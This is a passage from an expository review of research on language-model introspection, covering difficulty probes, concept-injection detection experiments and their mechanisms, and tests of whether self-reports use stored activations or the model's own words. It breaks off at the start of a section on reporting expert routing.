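If M represents how hard a question is in general, it should follow the difficulty that people experience. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores from students' results, and ran language models on each problem several times to measure their success rates. Probes on activations from before the answer predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64.

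So the activations contain clearer information about what students find hard than about what the model will get wrong. An earlier paper, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), reports a similar contrast, with 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from language models' attempts, though it used different problems for each. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe for human-rated difficulty gives quite different values, token by token, from the uncertainty in a model's output probabilities.

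Human difficulty only partly predicts which problems a model will fail, though. Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, which helped it solve problems that students find hard. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level of reasoning, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did.

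This counts against the probe's direction representing "most people would find this hard", but the direction could still represent something else about the input. Suppose a model is bad at geometry problems that students find easy. A probe trained on the model's failures would soon associate geometry with failure, and it could detect geometry from the words of the problem. A classifier based only on word frequencies did partly predict the model's success, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47. The probe's higher scores could reflect the model's state or information about the problem that word frequencies miss.

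Statistical adjustment for difficulty is also weak because students' results are an imperfect measure of what makes a problem hard. If M also responds to difficulty, it can add information about errors after the adjustment, even in a fork, because it measures difficulty differently. Comparing closely matched questions would be safer, such as birth-year questions about two equally obscure people, where the model has learned only one of the two birth years.

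### Teaching the model the answer

An even better test would use the same person twice. Researchers could record M for a question about an obscure person, fine-tune the model on documents that contain her birth year, and ask the question again in the same words. Her name would still be as obscure in the world, but the model's support would now be concentrated on one year. If M represents only the name's obscurity, it should stay high.

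But the documents also make the name familiar to the model. To separate familiarity from support, some of the training should repeat the name without revealing the birth year. The next table gives the value M should have if it depends on how familiar the name is, how spread out the support is, or whether the coming answer is wrong.

| What the model learns about the person | Follows unfamiliarity | Follows spread support | Follows coming errors |
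|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | High | High |
| Her profession, many times | Low | High | High |
| Her true birth year | Low | Low | Low |
| Two birth years, equally often | Low | High | High when it picks the wrong one |
| One false birth year | Low | Low | High |

The last row resembles the earlier case of a mistaken date that a hundred websites copied. Evidence suggests that many signals would miss such errors. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls incorrect knowledge as when it answers correctly. That would fit a signal of familiarity or spread support better than a signal that means "my answer will be wrong".

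Researchers would have to freeze the probe before fine-tuning so it couldn't adapt to the new answers. They would also need to check M on people who don't appear in the new documents, because fine-tuning can shift activations generally.

Even the ideal result wouldn't establish a chain, because fine-tuning can change every path through the network. In a fork, fine-tuning might strengthen the connection from the name to the right year and separately weaken the connection from the name to M. M and the support would then change together during training, although neither affected the other while the model processed the question. Only an intervention during a single run, such as an interchange intervention, can rule this out.

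The nearest published experiment taught models preferences instead of facts. As Singh and colleagues describe it, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as condos on behalf of invented people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, which the training examples reflected but never stated. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models could not have guessed the weights from the question alone.

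This is good evidence that training changed the reports along with the choices. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the fine-tuning may have stored a description of the preferences, which the models later recalled like any other fact.

### Models that predict labels for their own activations

Other researchers ask the model itself to report what a probe would read from its activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran models on sentences describing good and bad behavior and labeled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its average activation lay along a chosen direction. They then showed the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to predict the label of a new one. One direction came from a probe that separated moral from immoral behavior. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular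 directions ordered by how much of the variation in the activations they capture.

The models' predictions improved with more examples and were best for the moral direction. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report some of their own activations.

Singh and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Someone who saw kind acts labeled 1 and cruel acts labeled 0 could continue the pattern without knowing that activations exist. To test this, they randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction, but a sentence's meaning no longer helped predict where the model's activations fell along it. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. The result held for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and for a Qwen model.

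Ji-An and colleagues had a partial answer to this objection. Many principal components have no clear meaning, and the models predicted labels for those with some success too. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer combines them. These probes matched or exceeded the models at predicting the labels derived from the first principal component, and other components gave similar results. The words of the sentence were therefore enough to predict labels that came from deep inside the network.

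The shuffling test is the less conclusive of the two. A person may be able to tell she is angry without being able to report the activity of an arbitrary set of her neurons. Similarly, a model might monitor only the directions it uses, and a direction from shuffled labels is unlikely to be one of them. The embedding probes don't have this problem, but like any input-only baseline, they can't show how the model made its predictions.

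The second set-up is closer to the running example because its labels describe the strength of competing answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models questions along with a false suggestion, such as that Fiat makes a car that Nissan makes. They measured how dominant each answer was inside the model by inserting its activations into a neutral prompt and counting how often the model then wrote that answer's name. They labeled these scores low, middle or high. After seeing 30 labeled examples, the models had to predict the label for a new question.

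Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same labels from the input embeddings of just two names. One version used the subject of the question and the false answer, which both appear in the prompt. The other used the true and false answers. The probes received no other information, not even that the prompt contained a false suggestion. The table gives accuracies on a test set with equal numbers of each label, where chance is 33%.

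| Model, and the answer whose dominance the label measures | Model's own predictions | Probe on subject and false answer | Probe on true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

With the original mix of labels, the probes also did at least as well as the models, though for Llama and the false answer the gap was small, with the probes at 55% or 57% and the model at 54%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up simple properties such as how common a name is. In the running example, that property would be X, the obscurity of the name.

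The comparison somewhat favored the probes, which learned from 450 examples while the models learned from 30. This difference matters for judging which is better at the task, but less for the conclusion that the labels are largely predictable without access to the model's internal states.

The intervention test described earlier injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text. On the factual questions, this raised the share of Gemma's predictions that called the false answer highly dominant from 17% to 47%. The increase seems to show that the model doesn't rely on the text alone, but Singh and colleagues reasonably reply that the model may compute its prediction from its representations of the two names, which the injection disturbs. Adding a representation of "Fiat" is somewhat like mentioning Fiat again in the prompt, and could change both the answer's dominance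 and the prediction without the prediction depending on the dominance. A better test would change the dominance while leaving the representations of the names alone.

A similar problem affects claims that models can control their activations. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to write a sentence that would produce a given label, but a model can produce a "moral" activation by writing a kind sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) instead had four models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without telling them that the score came from their activations. In the main example, the activations drifted in the same direction whether the feedback rewarded that direction, the opposite one or nothing in particular. Across all the tests, some effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent.

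### Privileged access

These controls all test whether a self-report depends on internal states in a way that an outsider couldn't match. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a definition without this requirement, in which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. One of its examples is a model that writes a sentence and then infers from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is high or low.

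Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but she hasn't introspected. For introspection, Song and colleagues require a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

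The limit on an outsider's resources is important because the text determines every activation. Without that limit, an outsider could run a copy of the network on the same question and measure the support directly, so no internal state would be hidden from them.

Song and colleagues applied their criterion to temperature. They asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then say whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models given the prompt and the sentence were about as accurate, and no model did better than chance.

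Some studies have found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. In *Looking Inward*, models predicted their own behavior better than a second model did, even though the second model had trained on the first one's behavior. Such comparisons depend on making the two models as equal as possible. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* requires that both have the same resources for training and for producing answers. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar the two models' predictions are, since a model may predict itself better only because the two learned from different data. Independent observers are still uncommon in this field. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) finds only one earlier use of an observer that judged a model's visible output, and it concerned a sampling setting rather than an altered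 internal state.

By this standard, correctness probes give modest support for a state reading on factual questions and hardly any in mathematics. The outsiders in those studies had access to the model's past record, which might count as special knowledge, so Song's criterion could be somewhat easier to meet than the comparison suggests.

Privileged access is also different from content. Singh and colleagues note that a model could predict its own behavior by working out the answer it would give and then identifying the property in question from that answer. An outsider might be unable to match this, even though nothing in the process has to represent an internal state. Content doesn't require privileged access either. If the support were spread out for every obscure name and peaked for every common one, anyone could infer the support from the name. M might still be about the support, but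 none of these controls could reveal it.

### A judgment that depends on one's own state

Suppose M passes every control. It predicts errors better than any outsider, follows the support when difficulty is equal, and falls when the model learns the birth year but not when it learns the profession. Suppose interventions during a single run also confirm that M depends on the support. The fork would then be very unlikely, but a relay would not be.

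A teacher might judge how hard an exam question is by how much trouble she has solving it. Her judgment then depends on her own state, and a colleague who only reads the question may not be able to predict it. If someone shows her a trick for solving the question, she will rate it as easier, and her new rating may well be wrong because her students haven't learned the trick. Her judgment would pass all of the controls, yet it is about the question. In the same way, M could fall after the model learns an obscure person's birth year and still be about how hard the question is.

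## Whether models that detect injected concepts represent their own states

Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing the text it reads, for example by adding a vector for bread. A classifier that sees only the text can't detect this change, so a model that distinguishes injected trials from ordinary ones has privileged access to some fact about its activations. Establishing that anything in the model represents that fact is harder.

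### Lindsey's criteria and experiment

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the aspect of the state that it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the network, not through words the model has already written. A model steered to obsess over bread could otherwise read its own first few sentences and infer the obsession.
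4. Metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that favor the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that has become the most likely word. The sentence is true and depends on the model's state, but nothing in the model registered that state before the word appeared. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an injected concept. A vector for bread can make the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious way to make "yes" more likely.

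The experiment has five steps:

1. Make a vector for each of 50 random words. For bread, record the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
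4. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.
5. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before naming the concept. Another language model does the grading.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although the true rate could be as high as 3%.

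Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions it normally answers with "no", so they did not simply bias it toward "yes". The model still succeeded on 18% of trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked after answering "no", which suggests it was not claiming to detect a thought only as an excuse to talk about the concept. To test whether injections make models hallucinate text, Lindsey injected a concept while models read an unrelated sentence, then asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models performed well above chance at the two tasks together, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

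Lindsey acknowledges that none of this directly demonstrates metacognitive representation. The indirect argument is that a network can't turn a vector for bread into the answer "yes" without computing something about the vector, such as whether it fits the context. But a relay could compute that too. When a sentence contains a word that doesn't belong, later layers may compute a mismatch, but that signal is about the sentence. An injected vector might likewise produce a signal that means "bread doesn't belong in this conversation", which is about the conversation, not about any activation.

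### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. At the setting they used most, the model reported about 39% of injections and gave no false alarms. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate part of a layer using a large dictionary of features, to search for the features involved.

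Researchers found two groups of features that affect whether a model reports an injected concept. "Gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "No", and are often most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", most common just after the layer of the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones, but they suppress a common set of gates.

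Interventions support this account. Resetting the top-ranked gates to their uninjected values during an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary runs made the model report nonexistent injections on up to 25% of trials. Switching off all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

The circuit is also more than a single direction that makes the model say "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors. For 23% of the pairs, the model detected both this difference and its opposite. If detection depended on one direction, a vector and its opposite could not both cause it.

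The main gate is a candidate for the representation that Lindsey's experiment left unidentified. It depends on the injection, is a separate variable from the injected vector, and responds similarly to many concepts. But its content is unclear. High activity might mean "nothing is unusual in my processing", or it might only mean "the answer to this question is no", since many gate features also respond to text just before or within negative answers.

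The training history slightly favors the second reading. Before any training as an assistant, the base model claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, another model with public checkpoints, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. Training on any one of the data domains tested produced some ability to detect injections, and no single domain was necessary. Such training seems more likely to have taught the model when to deny things in general than to have selected the gates for monitoring activations.

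The reported rates probably understate how often a model registers an injection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a weaker strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector on every trial raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Explanations in the prompt can also help. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model given a document about how models might access earlier activations detected 39.9% of injections that had ended before the question, with 0.8% false alarms.

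### Noticing something without identifying it

A model might detect which concept was injected, or only that something is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen reported 54% of injections at the best layer and Llama reported 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials.

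Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". When wrong, both models tended to name common, concrete, pleasant things. If the detection mechanism read the injected concept, the wrong guesses would probably be related to that concept instead.

Lederman and Mahowald found other differences between detecting an injection and identifying the concept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in later layers. When they made the model mention the concept before the question, for example by replacing its "Ok" with "Bread", identification improved more than detection. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while right ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to detect early that something is odd, and then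 the continuing injection sometimes pushes it toward the right word.

A state can be about an activation without specifying what the activation represents, just as someone can see that a page is smudged without being able to read it. By Shea's stricter test, "one of my activations is unusual" would not be a metarepresentation, because it leaves out what the activation represents, but it would still be about the network's state rather than the input. Lederman and Mahowald's finding therefore limits what the detection signal could mean, but does not establish whether the signal is about the network's state or the input.

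In a control that tests more directly whether the reports are about the model itself, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. A signal that its own activations were unusual would give it no reason to answer "yes" about another model. At other layers, Qwen answered "yes" more often when asked about itself, but it also sometimes answered "yes" to absurd questions. At one setting, it did so on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than this at these layers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains after allowing for its bias toward "yes".

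### Reporting where the injection was

A general tendency to say "yes" can't help a model pick the right position among several. For this reason, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) favors tasks in which the model must say which part of the text an injection affected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) used a strict version of this task, in which each prompt listed ten labeled words. The researchers injected a concept at one word or at none, and the model had to answer with the word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

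| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right position after an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Answered "none" without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. But the concepts came from the 300 that each model had located best in a preliminary search of its English vocabulary, so the models would do worse on typical concepts.

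The researchers then identified a set of 32 "gate heads", attention heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model outputs a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influence which position it outputs. To separate these roles, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models output the injection position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run on 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads during an injection, the models output "none" much more often, even when the router heads' outputs still came from an injected run.

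The study presents this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because the network does not translate an injection straight into a label. That is a fair argument against the simplest alternative, but a mechanism can control whether information reaches the output without representing anything about that information. A radio's volume knob, for example, can silence a station without representing anything about it.

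A further experiment replaced the concepts with random vectors of the same relative size. The models rarely located these, and they named a position no more often than they did without any injection. According to the study, this counts against a generic anomaly detector. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, since it sets carefully selected concepts against unselected random directions. Lindsey had also suggested that an anomaly detector might cover only certain directions, and such a detector would miss most random vectors. (Opus 4.1 did report 9 of 100 random vectors, but only when they were much larger than the concept vectors it usually detected.)

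Because of how the concepts were injected, the models' reports could be about the text rather than their own activations. In the first few layers, the researchers added vectors three to six times as long as the original activations. Nearly the whole network then processed the altered activations as if the text had produced them. A signal meaning "the word at position 6 is garbled" would explain the answers about as well as one meaning "my activation at position 6 has changed".

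Writing the concept's name at one of the ten positions, without injecting anything, did not lead the models to pick that position. This control doesn't rule out that the models were detecting strange text, because one more ordinary word in a list of unrelated words isn't strange.

### Pushing the concept through the prompt

In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which they inject nothing. Before the usual question, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with sushi, for example, and must bring it up in every response. The table shows how often three models reported an injection when they could choose only between an injection and no injection.

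| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the prompt as after a real injection, though its rates varied widely between concepts. Llama 3.1 8B hardly distinguished the two. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, so its results are not very informative. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B replicated Lindsey's result most clearly, but they also labeled prompt trials as injections.

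Singh and colleagues then let the models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma failed as well. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance with one wording of the instructions. With a more conversational wording, it answered as follows:

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
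| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Concept injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Concept pushed by the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly. But Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after real injections as after the prompt, which suggests it is somewhat sensitive to the difference.

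Responses to the prompt may not be mistakes about the model's own state. A prompt that tells a model to think constantly about sushi also puts sushi into its activations, so a mechanism that monitored activations for unusually prominent concepts should respond to both the prompt and an injection. Similarly, someone with a song stuck in her head knows it is there, even if she can't tell whether she heard it in a shop or thought of it herself.

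Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor could represent the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. A model could also pass their test by recognizing some sign of an injection, without representing its own states. Their result is good evidence that these models' reports do not specifically track interventions, but the test can't establish whether the reports come from a higher-order representation.

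The set-up may also exaggerate the confusion. The added text is an instruction to talk about the concept, and the model is asked to name a concept only if it reports an intervention. The model could therefore report an intervention merely because it was following instructions. Macar and colleagues tested this possibility in injection trials by giving Gemma another way to mention a concept, or by penalizing any mention, and found moderate detection in both cases. Singh and colleagues' prompt includes no other way to mention a concept.

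The injected trials have a different problem. Singh and colleagues chose the layers at which each model detected injections most accurately, which were all between layers 2 and 8 in networks with dozens of layers. Most of the network then processed the injected concept much as it would process text, as in the experiment with ten words. Injections two thirds of the way through the network, where Opus 4.1 did best, might be easier to tell apart from a prompt.

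Stronger models may do better too. Singh and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025, because outsiders can't inject concepts into the Claude models that Lindsey used. Even the September 2026 study used models with no more than 12 billion parameters, far behind the strongest current ones. Improvement isn't guaranteed, however. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's comparison, but the other Claude models' performance didn't closely follow their general ability.

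### A cue and what it indicates

Even perfect detection could come from a simple mechanism, such as Singh and colleagues' rule that reports tampering whenever an activation's norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a threshold. Large injections usually increase the norm. For example, adding a perpendicular vector twice as long as the activation multiplies the activation's norm by √5, or about 2.2. The rule's reports could meet Lindsey's first three criteria but not the fourth.

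Researchers could test whether a detector responds to an activation's norm (its length) or to the intervention. They could find ordinary text that produces activations with unusually large norms, and they could inject a concept and then scale the resulting activation back to its original norm. A detector that responds to the norm would react to the ordinary text and miss the rescaled injection.

The injected vector's norm alone does not seem to explain the published results. Macar and colleagues ruled it out as the reason Gemma detects some concepts and not others, and the random vectors in the September 2026 study did not trigger reports even though they had the same relative size as the concept vectors. Some other cue may still explain the results.

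Responding to a cue doesn't prevent a signal from being about something else, however, as with the smoke alarm. Singh and colleagues accordingly propose three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for a higher-order content without proving it:

- The signal generalizes in a way that fits its proposed content. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
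- Later parts of the network use it as information about the model's processing, for example to decide when to hedge.
- Researchers can separate the proposed content from the cue that activates the signal, as with the norm and the intervention.

The evidence on generalization is mixed. Gemma's gates respond to many different concepts, and often to both a vector and its opposite, but models seldom report random vectors. This pattern fits a signal that means "some concept is unusually active" better than one that means "my processing is abnormal". The narrower signal would be correct when it responded to a prompt about sushi, but we would then also expect Gemma to report more than 11% of real injections.

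An interchange intervention could help distinguish detecting that an activation was altered from detecting that it is odd in its context. In the sentence "She spread butter on the volcano", a researcher could replace the activation at "volcano" with one from a run in which the sentence ends in "bread". The replacement fits the sentence better than the original did, so a detector of anomalies should respond less than it did to the original, while a detector of interventions should still register the change.

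This still wouldn't tell us whether an anomaly signal is about the text or the activation. To determine that, we need to know which mechanisms use the signal. A mechanism that responds by asking the user to clarify helps only when the text is odd, while one that discards the activation and computes a new one from the text helps only when the activation is faulty. None of the injection experiments identifies a mechanism of the second kind.

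Training also matters on theories that base content on history. Lindsey notes that the Claude models never encountered concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for another purpose. On these theories, the signal can't mean "someone has injected a concept", because no mechanism ever benefited from the signal corresponding to an injection.

Macar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model until it detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. The case that this model's detector is about changes to the model's own activations is much stronger than for a model not trained for the task, because training selected the detector for detecting those changes. Singh and colleagues set such models aside because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. That is a good reason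 not to generalize from them, but a narrow mechanism can still be about an internal state.

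## Earlier activations or the model's own words

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birth year, and the user then asks how sure it was. By then the computation that produced the answer is over. The model might still have access to M, the uncertainty signal from the end of the question. But it could also judge from the wording of its answer, try the question again, or rely on a general fact about itself. All four could lead to the same accurate report, but only the first uses M.

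### What words and stored values carry

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. The token preserves little of the computation behind it. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits. The answer "1950" looks the same whether the model gave that year a probability of 90% or 30%.

Attention gives later positions a second source of information. At each layer, the network turns the activation at every position s into two vectors, a key k(s) and a value v(s), and stores both. A later position t computes a query q(t) and receives the weighted sum

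Σ a(t, s) v(s), with a(t, s) proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The positions whose keys best match the query contribute most. Because the values come from activations with thousands of entries, they could carry how spread the support was, even though the answer doesn't mention it.

This route is also limited, because stored information can move to later positions only at higher layers. If M forms at layer 40, later positions can use it only from layer 41 upwards. The final probabilities aren't stored, because the network computes them after the last layer and passes on only the chosen token. The temperature setting isn't stored either, so a model can learn its temperature only from its own words or from what someone tells it.

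Text can still reveal a lot about its source, so a model can respond differently to its own writing without any record of having written it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read replies that each of them had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own replies than when reading another model's.

In normal use, the text and the weights determine the stored keys and values, apart from small rounding differences, so someone who deleted the keys and values could rebuild them from the transcript. To find out whether a report depends on earlier activations or on the model's own words, researchers have to change the stored keys or values without changing the text.

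A report that depends on stored values may not be about an earlier activation, because a transformer reads all earlier text by attending to stored keys and values. When a model works out that "she" refers to Marie Curie, it uses the keys and values stored at her name, but the resulting state is about Curie. Stored values can pass information between positions, just as activations can pass it between layers.

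### Replies the model did not choose

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey used this to test whether models check a reply against what they had been about to say. He asked Claude models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

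When Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled reply, Claude Opus 4.1 often claimed the word as its own instead and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the matching concept had a larger effect than injecting an unrelated one, and injecting it during the later question did not have a similar effect. The text was the same each time, so the model couldn't have based its answer on the text alone.

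Lindsey suggests that the model might retrieve a stored "intention", meaning its earlier prediction of the reply, or might recompute what it would have said. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because injecting bread into the sentence also changes how the model processes the sentence. If the model recomputed its reply using the altered keys and values, it might produce "bread" too. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be using anything between the raw text and a late representation of its intended reply.

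G. and Lindsey made a more precise change with an interchange intervention on Llama 3.1 70B. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. After the model had freely answered an open request, they replaced the keys and values at the user's words with those from the specific request. In all eight subject areas, this could make the model wrongly report that the beginning of its answer had been prefilled, though the swap didn't work at every moment they tried.

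The reverse test started with an open request and a prefilled beginning such as "Haggis is". In five subject areas, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the keys and values from the matching specific request reduced this to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model's report depended on a comparison it made when reporting.

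A simple signal of how surprising each word was does not explain the verdict. G. and Lindsey found directions that track surprise and the model's uncertainty about the next token, and split the swap's effect into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them. Only the perpendicular part changed the verdict, and it reproduced the whole effect.

They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the swapped values also carry the user's request, so the model may be comparing the answer with the request. An answer about pizza fits an open request for a food but not a request to describe haggis. Haggis would satisfy the open request too, but "Haggis is" may be an odd way to begin a reply to it. A better test would swap values between two open requests that ask for the same thing in different words and lead the model to choose different foods.

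### Concepts injected earlier in the conversation

In one of Lindsey's tests, models either named an injected concept or copied the sentence they were reading. This test also relies on stored values, because he injected the concept only at the words of the sentence, before the model answered. The models succeeded at both tasks, so later positions can retrieve two kinds of information from the same earlier positions.

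A model may need only different attention heads to copy words in one case and answer a question about its thoughts in another. Lindsey suggests that an instruction to copy could activate heads in early layers, which retrieve the words, while a question about thoughts could activate heads in later layers, which retrieve more abstract information. He doesn't find it surprising that such heads exist. Models regularly retrieve a word's spelling for one task and its meaning for another, and neither task requires the model to represent an activation as an activation.

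*Latent Introspection* separates the stored values from the text more strictly. The researchers added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it computed the keys and values for the first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They had fixed the model's reply in the first exchange in advance, so the transcript was identical with and without an injection.

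Without background information, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document mentioned earlier, which explains how later positions can use earlier activations and includes an abstract of Lindsey's findings, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The stored values must have carried the injection's effect.

The researchers also tested whether injections simply make "yes" more likely. Answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from a general influence on uncertain answers. Random vectors of matching size changed the answer by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors across the same prompts.

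The stored values also carried information about which concept was injected. The model had to choose a number from a shuffled list of nine concepts, so a bias toward saying the injected word could not produce the right answer by itself. With the document, the model's probabilities carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model gave "programming" 99.7% of its probability when that was the injected concept, but it also gave "programming" an average of 43% across all nine injected concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread.

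The prompt's effect makes it harder to interpret the reports as descriptions of a past intervention. The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had changed its weights. It did better when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", a question it could answer from the concept's continuing influence. The explanatory document doesn't reliably improve accuracy. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model claimed to detect an injection on 97% of the trials without one.

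The paper acknowledges that its results don't establish second-order monitoring. The injected representation may persist in the stored values, where later layers read it to answer the question. This process has privileged access to the earlier activations, but it could represent "programming" as a topic of the conversation rather than as something that happened inside the network.

### Reports on which part of the network was active

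Injected concepts are unusual, so Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report ordinary internal events. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Most of the experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. In a typical question, the model has to name the expert that the router ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". For one of the models, a random guess would be right one time in 256.

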